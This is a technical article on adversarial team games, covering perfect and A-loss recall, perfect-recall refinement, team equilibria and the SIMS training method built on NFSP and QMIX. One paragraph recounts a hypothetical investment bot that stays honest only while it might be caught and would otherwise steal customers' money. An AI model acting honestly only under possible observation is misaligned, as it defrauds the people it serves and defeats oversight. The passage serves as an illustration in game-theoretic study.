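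Lee and colleagues instead group the joint actions in a set of recorded games and give each group a probability equal to its share of the records. This reproduces the recorded behaviour, which isn't necessarily the best mix against an opponent who adapts. In their small test, they used the shared signal to diagnose errors, and they leave open when a team may rely on such a signal in actual play.

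## When can a team be treated as one player who never forgets?

A shared signal lets a team mix several plans, but the networks still need good plans to learn from. SIMS generates these plans in a changed version of the game, where the team acts as a single player who never forgets. The team can safely use what it learns there if the changed game gives it no options that it lacks in the real one. This depends on what the team would forget if it were a single player in the real game.

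### How a team of players with perfect memories can forget

The merged player, which Cacciamani and colleagues call the meta-player, is a single imagined player who moves for both T1 and T2 and knows at each move only what the teammate whose turn it is knows. In a card game, the merged player sees T1's card when it moves for T1. When it moves for T2, it sees T2's card and has forgotten T1's, even if both teammates have perfect memories.

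Formally, a player has perfect recall if σ(h) = σ(h′) whenever two positions *h* and *h′* in the game tree lie in the same information set of that player. Here σ(h) is the player's sequence, which lists in order every information set where the player moved on the way to *h* and the action it chose there. The sequence records what the player observed as well as what it did, because each information set represents what the player knew when it moved.

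In the coordination game, T2 has one information set with four positions, because the opponent and T1 may each have gone left or right. T2 has not moved before, so its sequence is empty in all four positions and it has perfect recall. The merged player has already moved once, as T1. Its sequence is (I₁, left) in two of the positions and (I₁, right) in the other two, where I₁ is T1's information set. Because these sequences differ within one information set, the merged player lacks perfect recall.

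In three-player Kuhn poker, suppose Players 1 and 2 have checked and Player 3 holds the jack. Player 3 cannot tell six deals apart, and Player 2 may hold the queen, the king or the ace. The merged player saw Player 2's card when it moved for Player 2, so the six positions have three different sequences, and the merged player again lacks perfect recall. Here it has forgotten a card, which turns out to be harmful, unlike forgetting only its own move as it did in the coordination game.

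### Kuhn's theorem

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can randomise separately at each information set without losing anything. For every probability distribution μ over complete plans, there is a behavioural strategy that reaches each leaf of the tree with the same probability, whatever the other players do. At each information set I, this strategy chooses action *a* with probability

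π(a | I) = μ(plans that lead to I and choose a there) / μ(plans that lead to I).

A plan "leads to I" if it chooses all of the player's own actions on the way to I. The formula works because, under perfect recall, every position in I has the same sequence of the player's own actions. A plan therefore leads to all of these positions or to none, and the fraction is the same whichever one the player is in.

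The unbalanced coordination game, with K for matching on the left and K/2 on the right, shows how this fails without perfect recall. The best coordinated strategy plays (L,L) with probability 1/3 and (R,R) with probability 2/3, which guarantees K/3. The formula gives left probability 1/3 at T1's information set, and also at T2's, because every plan leads there. The two choices are now independent, so both teammates go left only one time in nine, and the guarantee falls to K/9.

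Suppose instead that T2 can see T1's move. T2's information set splits into two, one after left and one after right, and the merged player has perfect recall. Only (L,L) leads to the first set, so by the formula T2 goes left there with certainty, and likewise goes right in the second set. The merged player goes left with probability 1/3 at T1's turn and repeats the same move at T2's turn, which guarantees K/3.

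The theorem's converse also holds. Foo and Schipper state that a game has perfect recall if and only if every distribution over plans has an equivalent behavioural strategy. So if a team's merged player forgets anything, even something harmless, the team has some coordinated strategies that its members cannot copy by randomising separately.

### Which memory losses are harmless?

If T1 and T2 have drawn the joint plan (L,L), T2 already knows that T1 went left, so T2 learns nothing new from seeing the move. This is why the team earns K/3 both in the original game with a shared draw and in the changed game without one.

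A player has A-loss recall if all its forgetting is of this kind. Formally, for any two positions *h* and *h′* in the same information set, either σ(h) = σ(h′), or the player passed through some earlier information set J on both paths and chose different actions there. The coordination game satisfies this condition because the positions T2 cannot tell apart differ only because of T1's move. Zhang and Sandholm call the same property "common external information" in *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions* (2021).

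In longer games, T2 repeats this reasoning. T2 looks for the first point where the team's sequence differs between the possible histories. By A-loss recall, the histories differ there in the action taken at an information set they share. The agreed plan fixes one action at that information set, so T2 can rule out every history with a different action. T2 then moves to the next difference, until all the remaining histories have the same team sequence.

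This requires the plan to be deterministic once the signal is known. If T1's network still randomizes privately after seeing the signal, T2 cannot work out the result, and seeing T1's move would give it an advantage. Every coordinated strategy is a mix of deterministic plans, so a team never needs private randomness, though it may need more signals without it.

Inflation, as Carminati and colleagues describe it, applies this reasoning to the game by splitting an information set in two if no single plan can lead to positions in both parts. The complete inflation is the game that results when no more splits are possible. Splitting T2's set in the coordination game raises the number of joint plans from four to eight, since T2 now needs an answer to left and an answer to right. But each plan makes one of T2's answers irrelevant, and removing the duplicates leaves four plans with the same results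 as before.

In Kuhn poker, inflation does not split Player 3's set of six positions. If the plan is for Player 2 to check with every card, play can reach any of the six, so Player 3 cannot infer anything about Player 2's card from the plan.

### Two meanings of "refinement"

The perfect-recall refinement of a game has the same tree and payoffs but finer information sets, so that the player has perfect recall. There can be many such versions. The standard choice is the coarsest, as in Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, which splits each information set exactly where the sequences differ. (The formal definition that Cacciamani and colleagues print has the inclusion the wrong way round, but their examples use the refinement in this sense.)

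The refinement restores only what the player once knew. In the balanced coordination game, T2 learns T1's move but not the opponent's, and the team's value stays at K/2. If the teammates could see the opponent's move, they would get K every time.

However, Cacciamani and colleagues describe the refinement in two ways, first as letting the teammates share their private information and later as letting them see each other's actions. These descriptions agree when the merged player has A-loss recall, because every difference between positions that it has forgotten comes from one of its own actions. Seeing all its past actions therefore lets it tell those positions apart.

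In Kuhn poker, all bets are public, so revealing teammates' actions changes nothing and the merged player still lacks perfect recall. A refinement that gives the merged player perfect recall must also show Player 3 which card Player 2 held. This splits Player 3's six positions into three pairs.

Revealing both hands at the deal would give the team more information than perfect recall requires. When Player 2 makes the team's first move holding the king, the merged player has not yet seen Player 3's card, so it has nothing to remember. In the coarsest refinement, Player 2 therefore still faces six possible deals, compared with two if both hands were open.

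This difference matters even in games with A-loss recall. Suppose someone tosses a coin before the game, and the team wins if T1's move matches it. T1 moves first without seeing the coin, and T2 then sees the coin but not T1's move. The merged player has forgotten only its own move, so the game has A-loss recall. The team wins half the time in the original game and in the refinement, but always wins if T2 shares the coin with T1 at the start. To avoid giving the team this help, a training procedure must reveal only what the merged player has already seen.

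### From the refined game back to the team

Cacciamani and colleagues say that a game has symmetric observability for the team if the merged player has A-loss recall. Despite the name, this doesn't quite require teammates to always see the same things, as the coin example shows. Their Theorem 1 states that in such a game G, every Nash equilibrium of the refinement G\* corresponds to a TMECor of G that reaches each leaf with the same probability, and vice versa. The proof goes as follows.

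1. The merged player's information sets are those of T1 and T2 put together. One of its complete plans is therefore a joint plan, and a probability distribution over its plans is a coordinated strategy. A TMECor of G is a Nash equilibrium between the merged player and the opponent when both may draw complete plans.
2. The merged player has A-loss recall by assumption. The opponent is a single player with perfect recall.
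3. Mamoru Kaneko and Jeffrey Kline proved that, under A-loss recall, the complete inflation of a game is its perfect-recall refinement. Inflating G therefore produces G\*.
4. Inflation does not change which probabilities over the leaves a player can bring about by drawing plans. Every coordinated strategy in G therefore has an equivalent in G\*, and every strategy in G\* has one in G.
5. The merged player has perfect recall in G\*, so Kuhn's theorem applies there. Each distribution over its plans has an equivalent behavioural strategy.

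The opponent's information sets are the same in both games, and payoffs depend only on the probability of reaching each leaf. So if neither side can gain by changing strategy in one game, neither can in the other.

Kuhn's theorem applies only after the refinement. T1 and T2 cannot use the behavioural strategy from G\* directly, because T2 doesn't see T1's move in G. They have to convert it back into a coordinated strategy, which needs a shared draw. According to *Behavior Strategies, Mixed Strategies and Perfect Recall* (Kaneko and Kline, 1995), behavioural strategies never fully make up for a lack of perfect recall.

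A-loss recall is also necessary. Kaneko and Kline prove that choosing complete plans at random fully makes up for missing recall exactly when the player has A-loss recall. The dissertation *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* (1994) states the result in terms of behaviour, that a player can play as if it had perfect recall exactly when it has A-loss recall. Without A-loss recall, the refined game therefore contains at least one strategy that the real team cannot carry out.

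Whether the team would gain from that strategy depends on the payoffs. Berker and colleagues show that perfect recall does not raise the best payoff in a one-player game with no chance moves, provided the player never passes through the same information set twice. The player can pick the best leaf in advance and follow the path to it. Perfect recall can help when there are chance moves. In one example, chance picks one of *n* options and the player has to copy it twice, but has forgotten it by the second time. The player wins one time in *n*, and would always win with perfect recall.

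In a zero-sum game, the refinement can never lower the team's value, because the team can ignore the extra information, but in other games it can. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that cannot remember whether a customer's free trial is over. The bot behaves honestly because it could be caught cheating if the trial is still running, so the customer trusts it. With perfect recall, the bot would behave well during the trial and then steal the money. The customer would expect this and refuse to use the bot, leaving both worse off.

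If the opponents are also a team, their merged player needs A-loss recall too. Zhang and Sandholm state their efficiency result for two teams that both have A-loss recall.

### Computing the equilibrium

Cacciamani and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that a TMECor can be computed in polynomial time in any game with symmetric observability. The algorithm first inflates the game. It then solves the resulting two-player zero-sum game by linear programming, which finds the best values of variables under linear constraints, and converts the merged player's strategy into a distribution over joint plans. Each of these three steps takes polynomial time.

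The linear program is small because it has one variable for each sequence instead of one for each plan. In the unbalanced coordination game, let q(L) and q(R) be the probabilities that the merged player first goes left or right. Let q(LL), q(LR), q(RL) and q(RR) be the probabilities of the four pairs of moves. The program is to maximise *v* subject to

q(L) + q(R) = 1,
q(LL) + q(LR) = q(L),
q(RL) + q(RR) = q(R),
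v ≤ K · q(LL),
v ≤ (K/2) · q(RR),

with no probability below zero. The first three lines say that the probability of reaching a decision must equal the total probability of the actions taken there. The last two give the team's payoff when the opponent goes left and when the opponent goes right. The solution is q(LL) = 1/3, q(RR) = 2/3 and v = K/3. To carry it out, the team draws (L,L) one third of the time and (R,R) otherwise.

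The reduction in size grows quickly. If the teammates play the game four times in a row and everyone sees the moves after each round, there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) joint plans even after removing duplicates, while the refined game has 3,511 sequences.

This is consistent with Celli and Gatti's result that finding a TMECor is NP-hard in general, because the hard games break the condition. In a version of the proof that Carminati and colleagues give, chance picks one clause of a logical formula and one of the three variables in it. T1 sees the variable and sets it to true or false. T2 sees only the clause and has to guess which variable chance picked. The team wins if the guess is right and T1's setting makes the clause true. The team's best chance of winning is a third of the largest share of clauses that can be true together. Finding it is NP-hard, even though the team has no opponent,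 because it would show whether the whole formula can be true. The game breaks the condition because the merged player has forgotten the variable by the time it moves for T2.

Theorem 2 requires both the shared draw and A-loss recall. Finding the best behavioural strategy is NP-hard for a player with A-loss recall, even if the opponent has perfect recall (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025). Theorem 2 therefore offers no shortcut for two teammates who can only toss private coins.

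Polynomial time here also means polynomial in the size of the game tree, which may be too large to write down for a realistic game. In that case Theorem 2 gives no usable algorithm, but Theorem 1 still applies, and it is the reason for training on the refined game.

### Which games satisfy the condition?

Cacciamani and colleagues give Goofspiel as a practical example. In this card game, all players simultaneously bid a card from their hand for a face-up prize card, and the highest bid wins. In the version they describe, the teammates see the opponent's bid only at the end of each round, and their only private information is the card they have just played. Suppose each player starts with 13 cards. When T2 makes its first bid, the opponent and T1 have each made one of 13 bids, so T2 cannot tell 169 positions apart. The refinement splits these positions into 13 sets of 13, one for each possible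 bid by T1, and the opponent's bid stays hidden. Goofspiel satisfies the condition because the merged player has forgotten only the bid it made as T1.

The team in the patrolling game can also be treated as one player who never forgets. Two guards start in the middle of a grid, and in each round they each move one cell or stay put. After three rounds, the opponent attacks one of four sites without having seen where the guards are. Because there are no cards and the opponent moves last, the merged player has nothing to forget except its own moves, whether or not the guards can see each other.

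All the games in the SIMS experiments (the coordination games and the patrolling game) therefore satisfy the condition, so the experiments don't show what happens when it fails.

Poker doesn't meet this condition. When Player 3 holds the jack after two checks, Player 2 may have checked with the queen or the king. The merged player's sequences differ between these two histories because it checked at different information sets. The difference comes from the deal, since the merged player never chose different actions at the same information set. The same is true of two defenders in bridge, who each see a hand that their partner doesn't.

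### Changing the order of the moves

Sometimes the order of moves is the only reason a team cannot be treated as one player who never forgets. In an example from Gimbert and colleagues, Alice and Bob are a team. Someone rolls a die with faces 0, 1 and 2. Alice learns only whether it shows 2, and she chooses heads or tails. Bob then chooses heads or tails without seeing the die or Alice's choice. They win if their choices match on an even number or differ on an odd one. Their best chance of winning is 2/3, which they get if both always choose heads.

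The merged player knows something about the die when it moves for Alice and has forgotten it when it moves for Bob, so it lacks A-loss recall. But neither teammate sees the other's choice, so the order of their choices doesn't matter. If Bob goes first, the merged player moves for him knowing nothing, then moves for Alice with her information about the die. It has forgotten only Bob's choice, so it has A-loss recall. Gimbert and colleagues say games like this have shuffled A-loss recall.

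The order of moves matters if someone computes or trains on the refined game. Suppose the team instead wins if Bob chooses heads exactly when the die shows 2. In the real game, Bob's best strategy is to always choose tails, which wins with probability 2/3. If Alice moves first in the refined game, Bob learns her information and the team always wins, using a strategy that Bob cannot play in the real game. If Bob moves first, Alice learns his choice, but too late to help him, so the value is 2/3, as in the real game.

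Gimbert and colleagues' algorithm for recognising such games works on the list of the team's possible action sequences:

1. If the list falls into groups that have no information set in common, it treats each group separately.
2. Otherwise, it looks for an information set that appears in every sequence. If there isn't one, the game doesn't have shuffled A-loss recall.
3. If there is one, it moves that set to the front, removes it from the sequences, and repeats the procedure for each action available there.

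In the die game, Bob's information set appears in every sequence, so the algorithm moves it to the front. Alice's two sets then fall into separate groups, and the algorithm stops. The running time is proportional to the size of the game. If several sets qualify in step 2, the algorithm can pick any of them.

If the opponent has perfect recall and the team has shuffled A-loss recall, the value of the game can be computed in polynomial time. Zhang and Sandholm mention an older class based on a similar idea, "triangle-free" games for teams of two, which can also be re-ordered into games with A-loss recall.

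Kuhn poker doesn't belong to the wider class. After Player 1 checks, Players 2 and 3 can hold any two different cards, so the sequences do not fall into separate groups. No information set appears in all of the sequences either, because each information set belongs to a particular card, so the algorithm stops at step 2.

Seeing a teammate's move can also prevent a reordering. If Bob can see Alice's choice but not the die, his choice may depend on hers, so he cannot simply go first. Gimbert and colleagues instead have Bob give two answers in advance, one in case Alice chooses heads and one in case she chooses tails. Alice's choice then determines which answer counts. The new game has A-loss recall but twice as many leaves.

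This kind of conversion works for every game in which the player never passes through the same information set twice, including every game for a merged player whose members have perfect recall. For die games of this type with more faces, the conversion only squares the size of the game. In other games, asking for every answer in advance makes the game far larger. Gimbert and colleagues construct a family of games whose size grows like n², but whose smallest equivalent with A-loss recall grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ.

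## How does SIMS learn by training on an easier game?

SIMS trains in two phases. In the first, neural networks play the refined game, where T2 can see what T1 did, and the algorithm records their moves. In the second, T1 and T2 each train a final policy to reproduce the recorded moves using a shared signal but not the extra information. Equilibrium play in the refined game is worth copying because, if the merged player has A-loss recall, an equilibrium of that game corresponds to a TMECor of the real one.

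Only the first phase uses payoffs. The second phase imitates the play from the first, so it cannot repair a bad strategy. Cacciamani and colleagues say that the first phase can use any method of generating play, and they tried two, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) and QMIX.

### Neural fictitious self-play

NFSP builds on fictitious play, where each side repeatedly replies to the other's average past play. In the refined version of the unbalanced coordination game, the team's best reply is (L,L) if the opponent has gone left more than a third of the time so far, and (R,R) if less. The opponent goes right when (L,L) makes up more than a third of the team's past play, and left when it makes up less. Each reply is a single fixed choice and both sides keep switching, but their averages settle at one third left and two thirds right, which is the equilibrium.

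NFSP does this with neural networks. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, gave each player a reply network, an average network and two memories. Training repeats these steps:

1. At the start of each game, every player chooses which network to use. In the poker experiments, this was the reply network with probability 0.1 and the average network otherwise.
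2. Each player stores its observations, actions and rewards in its first memory. If it is using the reply network, it also stores the observations and actions in its second memory.
3. The reply network learns from the first memory by Q-learning. It estimates a score Q(s, a), the payoff to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and moves this estimate towards r + max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the best score available in the next situation. Its policy is to take the action with the highest score, apart from occasional random moves.
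4. The average network learns from the second memory to predict which action the player took.

The second memory is too small to hold every record, so it keeps a random sample in which each past record is equally likely to appear. The average network therefore imitates how the player has acted over its whole history. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent records instead, training diverged.

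Averaging also needs perfect recall. To average two strategies at an information set, a player must weight each one by the probability that its own moves lead there, as in Kuhn's theorem. Sampling whole games produces these weights automatically, but only if the player remembers its own moves. The averages would lose the link between the teammates' moves in the original coordination game, but not in the refined game.

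Fictitious play is guaranteed to converge even if the replies are only approximately best. NFSP replaces the replies and the averages with trained networks, so the evidence that it works comes from experiments. In two-player Leduc poker, it reached an exploitability of 0.06, which a version that searches the whole game tree typically reaches after about 1,000 passes. In Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized poker game, it lost to the three best programs of a 2014 competition by 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who always folds.

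Stronger learners now exist for such games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), generic policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's action probabilities directly, usually did better than NFSP, though NFSP matched them in a few cases. Cacciamani and colleagues had the opposite experience in their coordination games, where policy-gradient methods struggled.

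### QMIX

QMIX is a method for purely cooperative teams. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, tested it on small battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit. Every agent has a network that scores its own actions from its own observations. A mixing network then combines these scores Q₁, Q₂, … into Q_tot, an estimate of the team's payoff for the joint action. The weights of the mixing network are never negative, so

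∂Q_tot / ∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a.

Raising one agent's score can therefore never lower the team's. If each agent picks its own highest-scoring action, together they pick the joint action with the highest Q_tot, without searching through all the combinations. Hypernetworks compute the mixing weights from the full state of the game, but the mixing network is needed only during training, so the agents can play without seeing that state.

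Rashid and colleagues point out that, because of this constraint, QMIX cannot exactly represent a payoff if one agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same time. The coordination game has such a payoff. Against the equilibrium opponent, (L,L) and (R,R) are each worth K/3 to the team, and the other two pairs are worth nothing. If T1's score for left is at least as high as its score for right, QMIX must value (L,R) at least as highly as (R,R), which is wrong. If T1's score for right is higher, QMIX must value (R,L) at least as highly as (L,L), which is also wrong.

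*Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) reports the same failure in a game with three actions each. The team earns 12 if both players choose A, loses 12 if only one does, and gets 0 otherwise. QMIX failed to represent these payoffs, while two methods without its monotonicity constraint recovered them accurately.

The refined game removes this obstacle in the coordination game because T2 sees T1's choice before moving. T2's own score for left can then be high if T1 chose left and low if T1 chose right.

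### Deleting the extra information

Cacciamani and colleagues show how the records change between the phases. Suppose T1 goes left and T2 then goes right. In the refined game, T1 observes "start of the game, teammate's action: none", and T2 observes "start of the game, teammate's action: left". The algorithm deletes "left" from T2's observation before storing the record in the memory used for imitation in the second phase, so both teammates' stored observations are the same. Cacciamani's slide presentation, *Multi-Agent Coordination through Signal Mediated Strategies*, also places the deletion at this point. Because the deletion happens when records are stored, the networks that play the refined game can keep using the extra information.

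The record stores the two actions as a pair. After the first phase converges, about a third of the pairs are (L,L) and two thirds are (R,R). T2 can no longer see why it went left, but in the data it still goes left exactly when T1 does. If each teammate learned only from its own half of the pairs, this link would be lost.

### Fitting the signals to the records

The second phase has to find a mix of signals and policies that would produce the same pairs. The signal ξ has n possible values, and a list of trainable parameters θ determines their probabilities μ(ξ₁), …, μ(ξ_n). Each teammate j has a policy network π_j that takes an observation *o* and a signal value and returns action probabilities. The probability that the team plays a pair t = (t₁, t₂) is then

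a(t | o) = Σ_k μ(ξ_k) · π₁(t₁ | o, ξ_k) · π₂(t₂ | o, ξ_k).

This is the same kind of mixture as in STAC, except that STAC gives every signal the weight 1/n. Training minimises

L = −log a(t | o) + β · Σ_k μ(ξ_k) · [H(π₁(· | o, ξ_k)) + H(π₂(· | o, ξ_k))],

averaged over the records. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the team gives high probability to the recorded pair. In the second term, H is the entropy of a teammate's action probabilities on a given signal. STAC adds entropy to the payoff to encourage random play, while SIMS adds it to the loss to discourage it.

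The cross-entropy already gives the teammates a reason to use the signal. If they ignored it and each went left a third of the time, their average loss on the coordination data would be 1.27, using natural logarithms. If one signal stood for (L,L) with weight 1/3 and another for (R,R) with weight 2/3, the loss would be 0.64, the lowest any model of these data can reach. SIMS's teammates can learn this division from the data, whereas STAC's have to discover it from payoffs while the opponent is also adapting.

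One update on the coordination game shows how the signals get their meanings. Suppose there are two signals, equally likely at first, and each teammate goes left with probability 0.6 on signal 1 and 0.4 on signal 2. The next record is (L,L), and β is zero.

1. The model gives this pair probability 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so the loss is −log 0.26 = 1.35.
2. Signal 1 contributes 0.18 of the 0.26, or 69 per cent, and signal 2 contributes 31 per cent. These shares determine how much the update changes each signal.
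3. With a step size of 1, the weight of signal 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.595.
4. The probability of going left rises from 0.6 to 0.664 on signal 1, and from 0.4 to 0.445 on signal 2.
5. The model now gives (L,L) probability 0.34.

An (R,R) record does the reverse and mostly changes signal 2, which ends up with the larger weight because (R,R) records are twice as common. The actual training steps were much smaller, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 records. If the two signals had started out identical, every record would have changed them in the same way, so the method relies on the networks' random initial weights to make the signals different.

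The entropy term matters when several mixes fit the data equally well. Suppose all four pairs are equally common in the records, as they might be early in the first phase. A single signal on which each teammate tosses a private coin fits these records perfectly, and so do four signals with one fixed pair each. The entropy term favours the four signals because their plans have zero entropy, compared with 1.39 for the coin tosses. With these pure plans, T2 can work out T1's move from the signal, and the equivalence between the two games relies on this.

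Cacciamani and colleagues keep β at zero for the first half of training and then raise it steadily to 1. They also collect the gradients for the signal probabilities over 20 iterations before each update. Both measures made training considerably more stable.

### What the loss misses in longer games

The formula for a(t | o) gives each signal the same weight at every point in the game. In real play, the team draws one signal and keeps it, so only some signals can lead to a given position. The difference matters if the team has to stay unpredictable after the opponent has seen some of its moves.

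In a two-round version of the balanced coordination game, everyone sees the first-round choices before the second round. The team should go left or right with equal probability in each round, whatever happened before. Suppose the team has four equally likely signals, and signals 1 and 2 mean left in the first round. After a first round of (L,L), the records contain equal numbers of (L,L) and (R,R) in the second. The model fits them perfectly if signals 1 and 3 mean left in the second round and signals 2 and 4 mean right, so seeing the first round doesn't help the opponent predict the second.

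The model would reach the same published loss if signals 1 and 2 meant left again and signals 3 and 4 meant right. But signals 3 and 4 never lead to this position, so the team would always go left twice in a row, and the opponent could win the second round. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the team has recovered the refined strategy. Weighting each signal by the probability that it leads to the position would fix this. The problem doesn't appear in the experiments' coordination games, because two fixed plans are enough for optimal play in them.

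### What happened in the experiments

The coordination games had unbalanced payoffs with K = 100. Each teammate moves once in coord-2 and twice in coord-4. SIMS had five signals, so several could share a plan as long as their weights added up correctly. The policy and value networks had two layers of 128 units. Cacciamani and colleagues compared SIMS with NFSP and QMIX on the original game, and with SIC-MADDPG, Chen and colleagues' version of MADDPG with an added signal and mutual-information reward. They evaluated each method on 100 games after every 50 training iterations and averaged the results over 10 runs.

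| Method | Game played in training | Signal | Result in the coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFSP | Original | None | Fell short of the TMECor |
| QMIX | Original | None | Fell short of the TMECor |
| SIC-MADDPG | Original, with teammates' actions visible in training | Fixed distribution | Fell short of the TMECor |
| SIMS with QMIX | Refined | Learned | Better than QMIX and SIC-MADDPG, but unstable |
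| SIMS with NFSP | Refined | Learned | Close to the TMECor, with exploitability falling towards zero |

Cacciamani and colleagues show these results as curves, without final scores. The curves track the team's average payoff, its exploitability, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the TMECor, which measures how far the team's probabilities are from the equilibrium's. SIMS with NFSP did well on all three.

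The failures of NFSP and QMIX were predictable because neither has a signal. In coord-2, teammates without a signal can guarantee at most 17 of the 100 points, while the TMECor guarantees 33. The two baselines also lack SIMS's refined game, so the comparison cannot show how much the signal and the refined game each contribute. SIC-MADDPG is a fairer opponent because it also has a signal. STAC would have been another, but Cacciamani and colleagues did not include it. Celli and colleagues had already reported that STAC found the TMECor of the unbalanced game with three signals.

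In the patrolling game with four sites and three moves, the team earns +1 if both guards are at the attacked site and −1 otherwise. If the guards use the signal to go to the same site, choosing each site a quarter of the time, they succeed one time in four and earn −0.5 on average. If they cannot see each other and choose separately, they can guarantee success only one time in 16, for an average of −0.875.

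In this game, SIMS with NFSP had four signals and reached the optimal payoff of −0.5, while NFSP alone did worse. Two signals could not have been enough. The guards must always end up together to reach that payoff, so each signal can stand for only one site, and two signals would leave two sites unguarded. This contradicts Cacciamani and colleagues' statement that two signals are enough for optimal play in all their games.

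The slides also list Goofspiel with different numbers of cards among the test games. None of the games in these experiments deals private cards to the teammates. Cacciamani and colleagues argue that training on the refined game gives useful data even when the merged player lacks A-loss recall, but their experiments don't test this. Cacciamani's slides list greater differences between what the teammates know as future work.

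### Why the QMIX version is unstable

The second phase is the same for both versions of SIMS, so the instability must come from the data. Cacciamani and colleagues explain that NFSP has a convergence guarantee in suitable games and QMIX does not. NFSP mostly plays its slowly changing average strategy, while QMIX always plays the joint action with the highest current score, apart from random exploration.

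In the coordination game, that action is one fixed pair, so the team and the opponent can keep switching sides in response to each other, as they did when STAC's signal was removed. The refined game stops the teammates from choosing different sides, but it doesn't stop this switching. The records then depend on how long the team has recently spent on each side. The signal policies copy those proportions, which may not be close to one third and two thirds.

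Heinrich and Silver found a similar problem in two-player Leduc poker. They trained DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method that also always takes the highest-scoring action, and its strategy was highly exploitable. They then trained a second network to imitate DQN's average behaviour, much as SIMS's second phase does with QMIX, but that average did not approach an equilibrium either. They attribute this to the greedy player's games, which closely resemble each other and cover few situations, so the networks train on a distribution that keeps shifting. Averaging the records afterwards did not help, because the players had never played against each other's averages.

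### A successor with teammate modelling

*PRR-TM* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *International Journal of Machine Learning and Cybernetics*) also uses perfect-recall refinement, combining it with teammate modelling to find equilibria in adversarial team games. Teammate modelling generally means that a player learns to predict a partner's behaviour or hidden information. SIMS has no such component, and its teammates rely on the signal alone.

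Predicting a partner's card is not the same as seeing it, so teammate modelling alone does not extend the equivalence theorem to card games. *Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* states that perfect-recall refinement does not apply when team members have private information and act in public.

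## What breaks when teammates hold private cards and act in public?

A-loss recall fails in poker betting and in the card play of bridge because the merged player forgets cards rather than its own moves. T2 can work out a hidden move from the agreed plan, but the plan doesn't determine which cards were dealt. The equivalence that SIMS relies on therefore fails too.

### Naming a card

T1 draws a jack, a queen or a king, each with probability 1/3, and then says "yes" or "no" aloud. T2 hasn't seen the card and has to name it. The team wins if T2 is right, and the opponent makes no moves.

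A joint plan sets T1's answer for each card and the card T2 names after each answer. Since there are only two answers, T2 can name at most two different cards, so any plan wins with at most two of the three cards. One of the best plans is for T1 to say "yes" with the jack and "no" otherwise, and for T2 to name the jack after "yes" and the queen after "no". It wins 2/3 of the time. Using a shared random draw to choose among plans doesn't help, because the average of several plans cannot beat the best of them.

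After T1 says "yes", T2's information set contains three positions. The merged player's sequences there are (I_J, yes), (I_Q, yes) and (I_K, yes), where I_J, I_Q and I_K are T1's information sets with the jack, queen and king. A-loss recall would require two of these histories to pass through the same earlier information set, with the merged player choosing a different action in each. None do, because the histories separated at the deal. Inflation doesn't split T2's set either, since a plan in which T1 always says "yes" can lead to all three positions.

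The perfect-recall refinement does split it, so T2 knows the card and always wins. The refined game is therefore worth 1, while the real game is worth 2/3. No network, signal or amount of training can close this gap. With 52 different cards, the refined team would still always win, but the real team would win one time in 26.

The refinement also removes T1's reason to say anything useful. If T2 already knows the card, "yes" and "no" are equally good whatever the card is, so T1 can always say "yes" and still play optimally. The real T2 would learn nothing from this and could only guess.

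### A message that the opponent can hear

In the hidden-message game from Carminati and colleagues, a team can use the secret coin described earlier to disguise an announcement that the opponent also hears. T1 privately sees a random bit *b* and announces a bit *m*. T2 and the opponent then guess *b* separately. The team gets +1 if T2 is right and the opponent is wrong, and −1 otherwise.

If T1 announces the true bit, the opponent can copy it and make the team lose every time. Without a shared draw, the best the team can guarantee is −1/2. After either message, let *r* be the probability that *b* is 1 and *t* the probability that T2 guesses 1. The team wins with probability *rt* if the opponent guesses 0, and (1−*r*)(1−*t*) if the opponent guesses 1. By the inequality used for the coordination game, the smaller of these is at most 1/4. Against an opponent who always makes the better guess,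 the team wins at most a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of at most 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2.

If a shared coin decides whether T1 announces the true bit or its opposite, the team wins half the time and earns 0 on average. The team cannot do better, because an opponent who guesses at random is right half the time.

In the refined game, the merged player remembers the bit, so T2 is always right. The team then wins half the time as long as the opponent learns nothing from the message, so the refined game also has value 0. Comparing the two values would suggest the refinement is harmless here.

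The refined game has many equilibria, but the real team can reproduce only one of them. In the refined game, T1 can announce 1 with any probability *q*, as long as *q* is the same for both values of the bit *b*, so always announcing 0 is as good as announcing a random bit. In the real game, T2 can always be right only if every joint plan makes T1 announce different messages for the two values of *b*. Under each plan, T1 then announces 1 for exactly one value of *b*, so the probabilities of hearing 1 when *b* is 0 and when *b* is 1 add up to one. These probabilities must also be equal, or the opponent would learn something about *b* from the message, so both must be 1/2.

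### What a team learns by copying the refined game

SIMS learns its final policies by fitting signals to games recorded in the refined game, after deleting the extra information. Cacciamani and colleagues write the loss for teammates who all have the same observation, which is no longer true once T1 has a private bit or card. A natural extension is to score a whole game at once. With signals ξ_k of probability μ(ξ_k), the model gives a message *m* and a guess *g* the probability

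P(m, g | b) = Σ_k μ(ξ_k) · π₁(m | b, ξ_k) · π₂(g | m, ξ_k),

and training raises this probability for the recorded games.

If the refined team always announced 0, the records would contain only zeros from T1, followed by guesses of 0 and 1 equally often. A team that copies this play also always announces 0, so its T2 has no information about the bit. T2 is right half the time, and the opponent is wrong in half of those cases, so the team earns −1/2. The signal cannot help because the team draws it before T1 sees the bit.

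Scoring whole games doesn't reliably solve this. Always announcing 0 and letting the signal decide the guess gives each recorded game a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 0.69. The shared-coin strategy earns 0 but has the same loss, because it gives each recorded game the same probability. It also sends message 1 half the time, though that message never appears in the records, so any extra term that scored T1's messages separately would rule it out.

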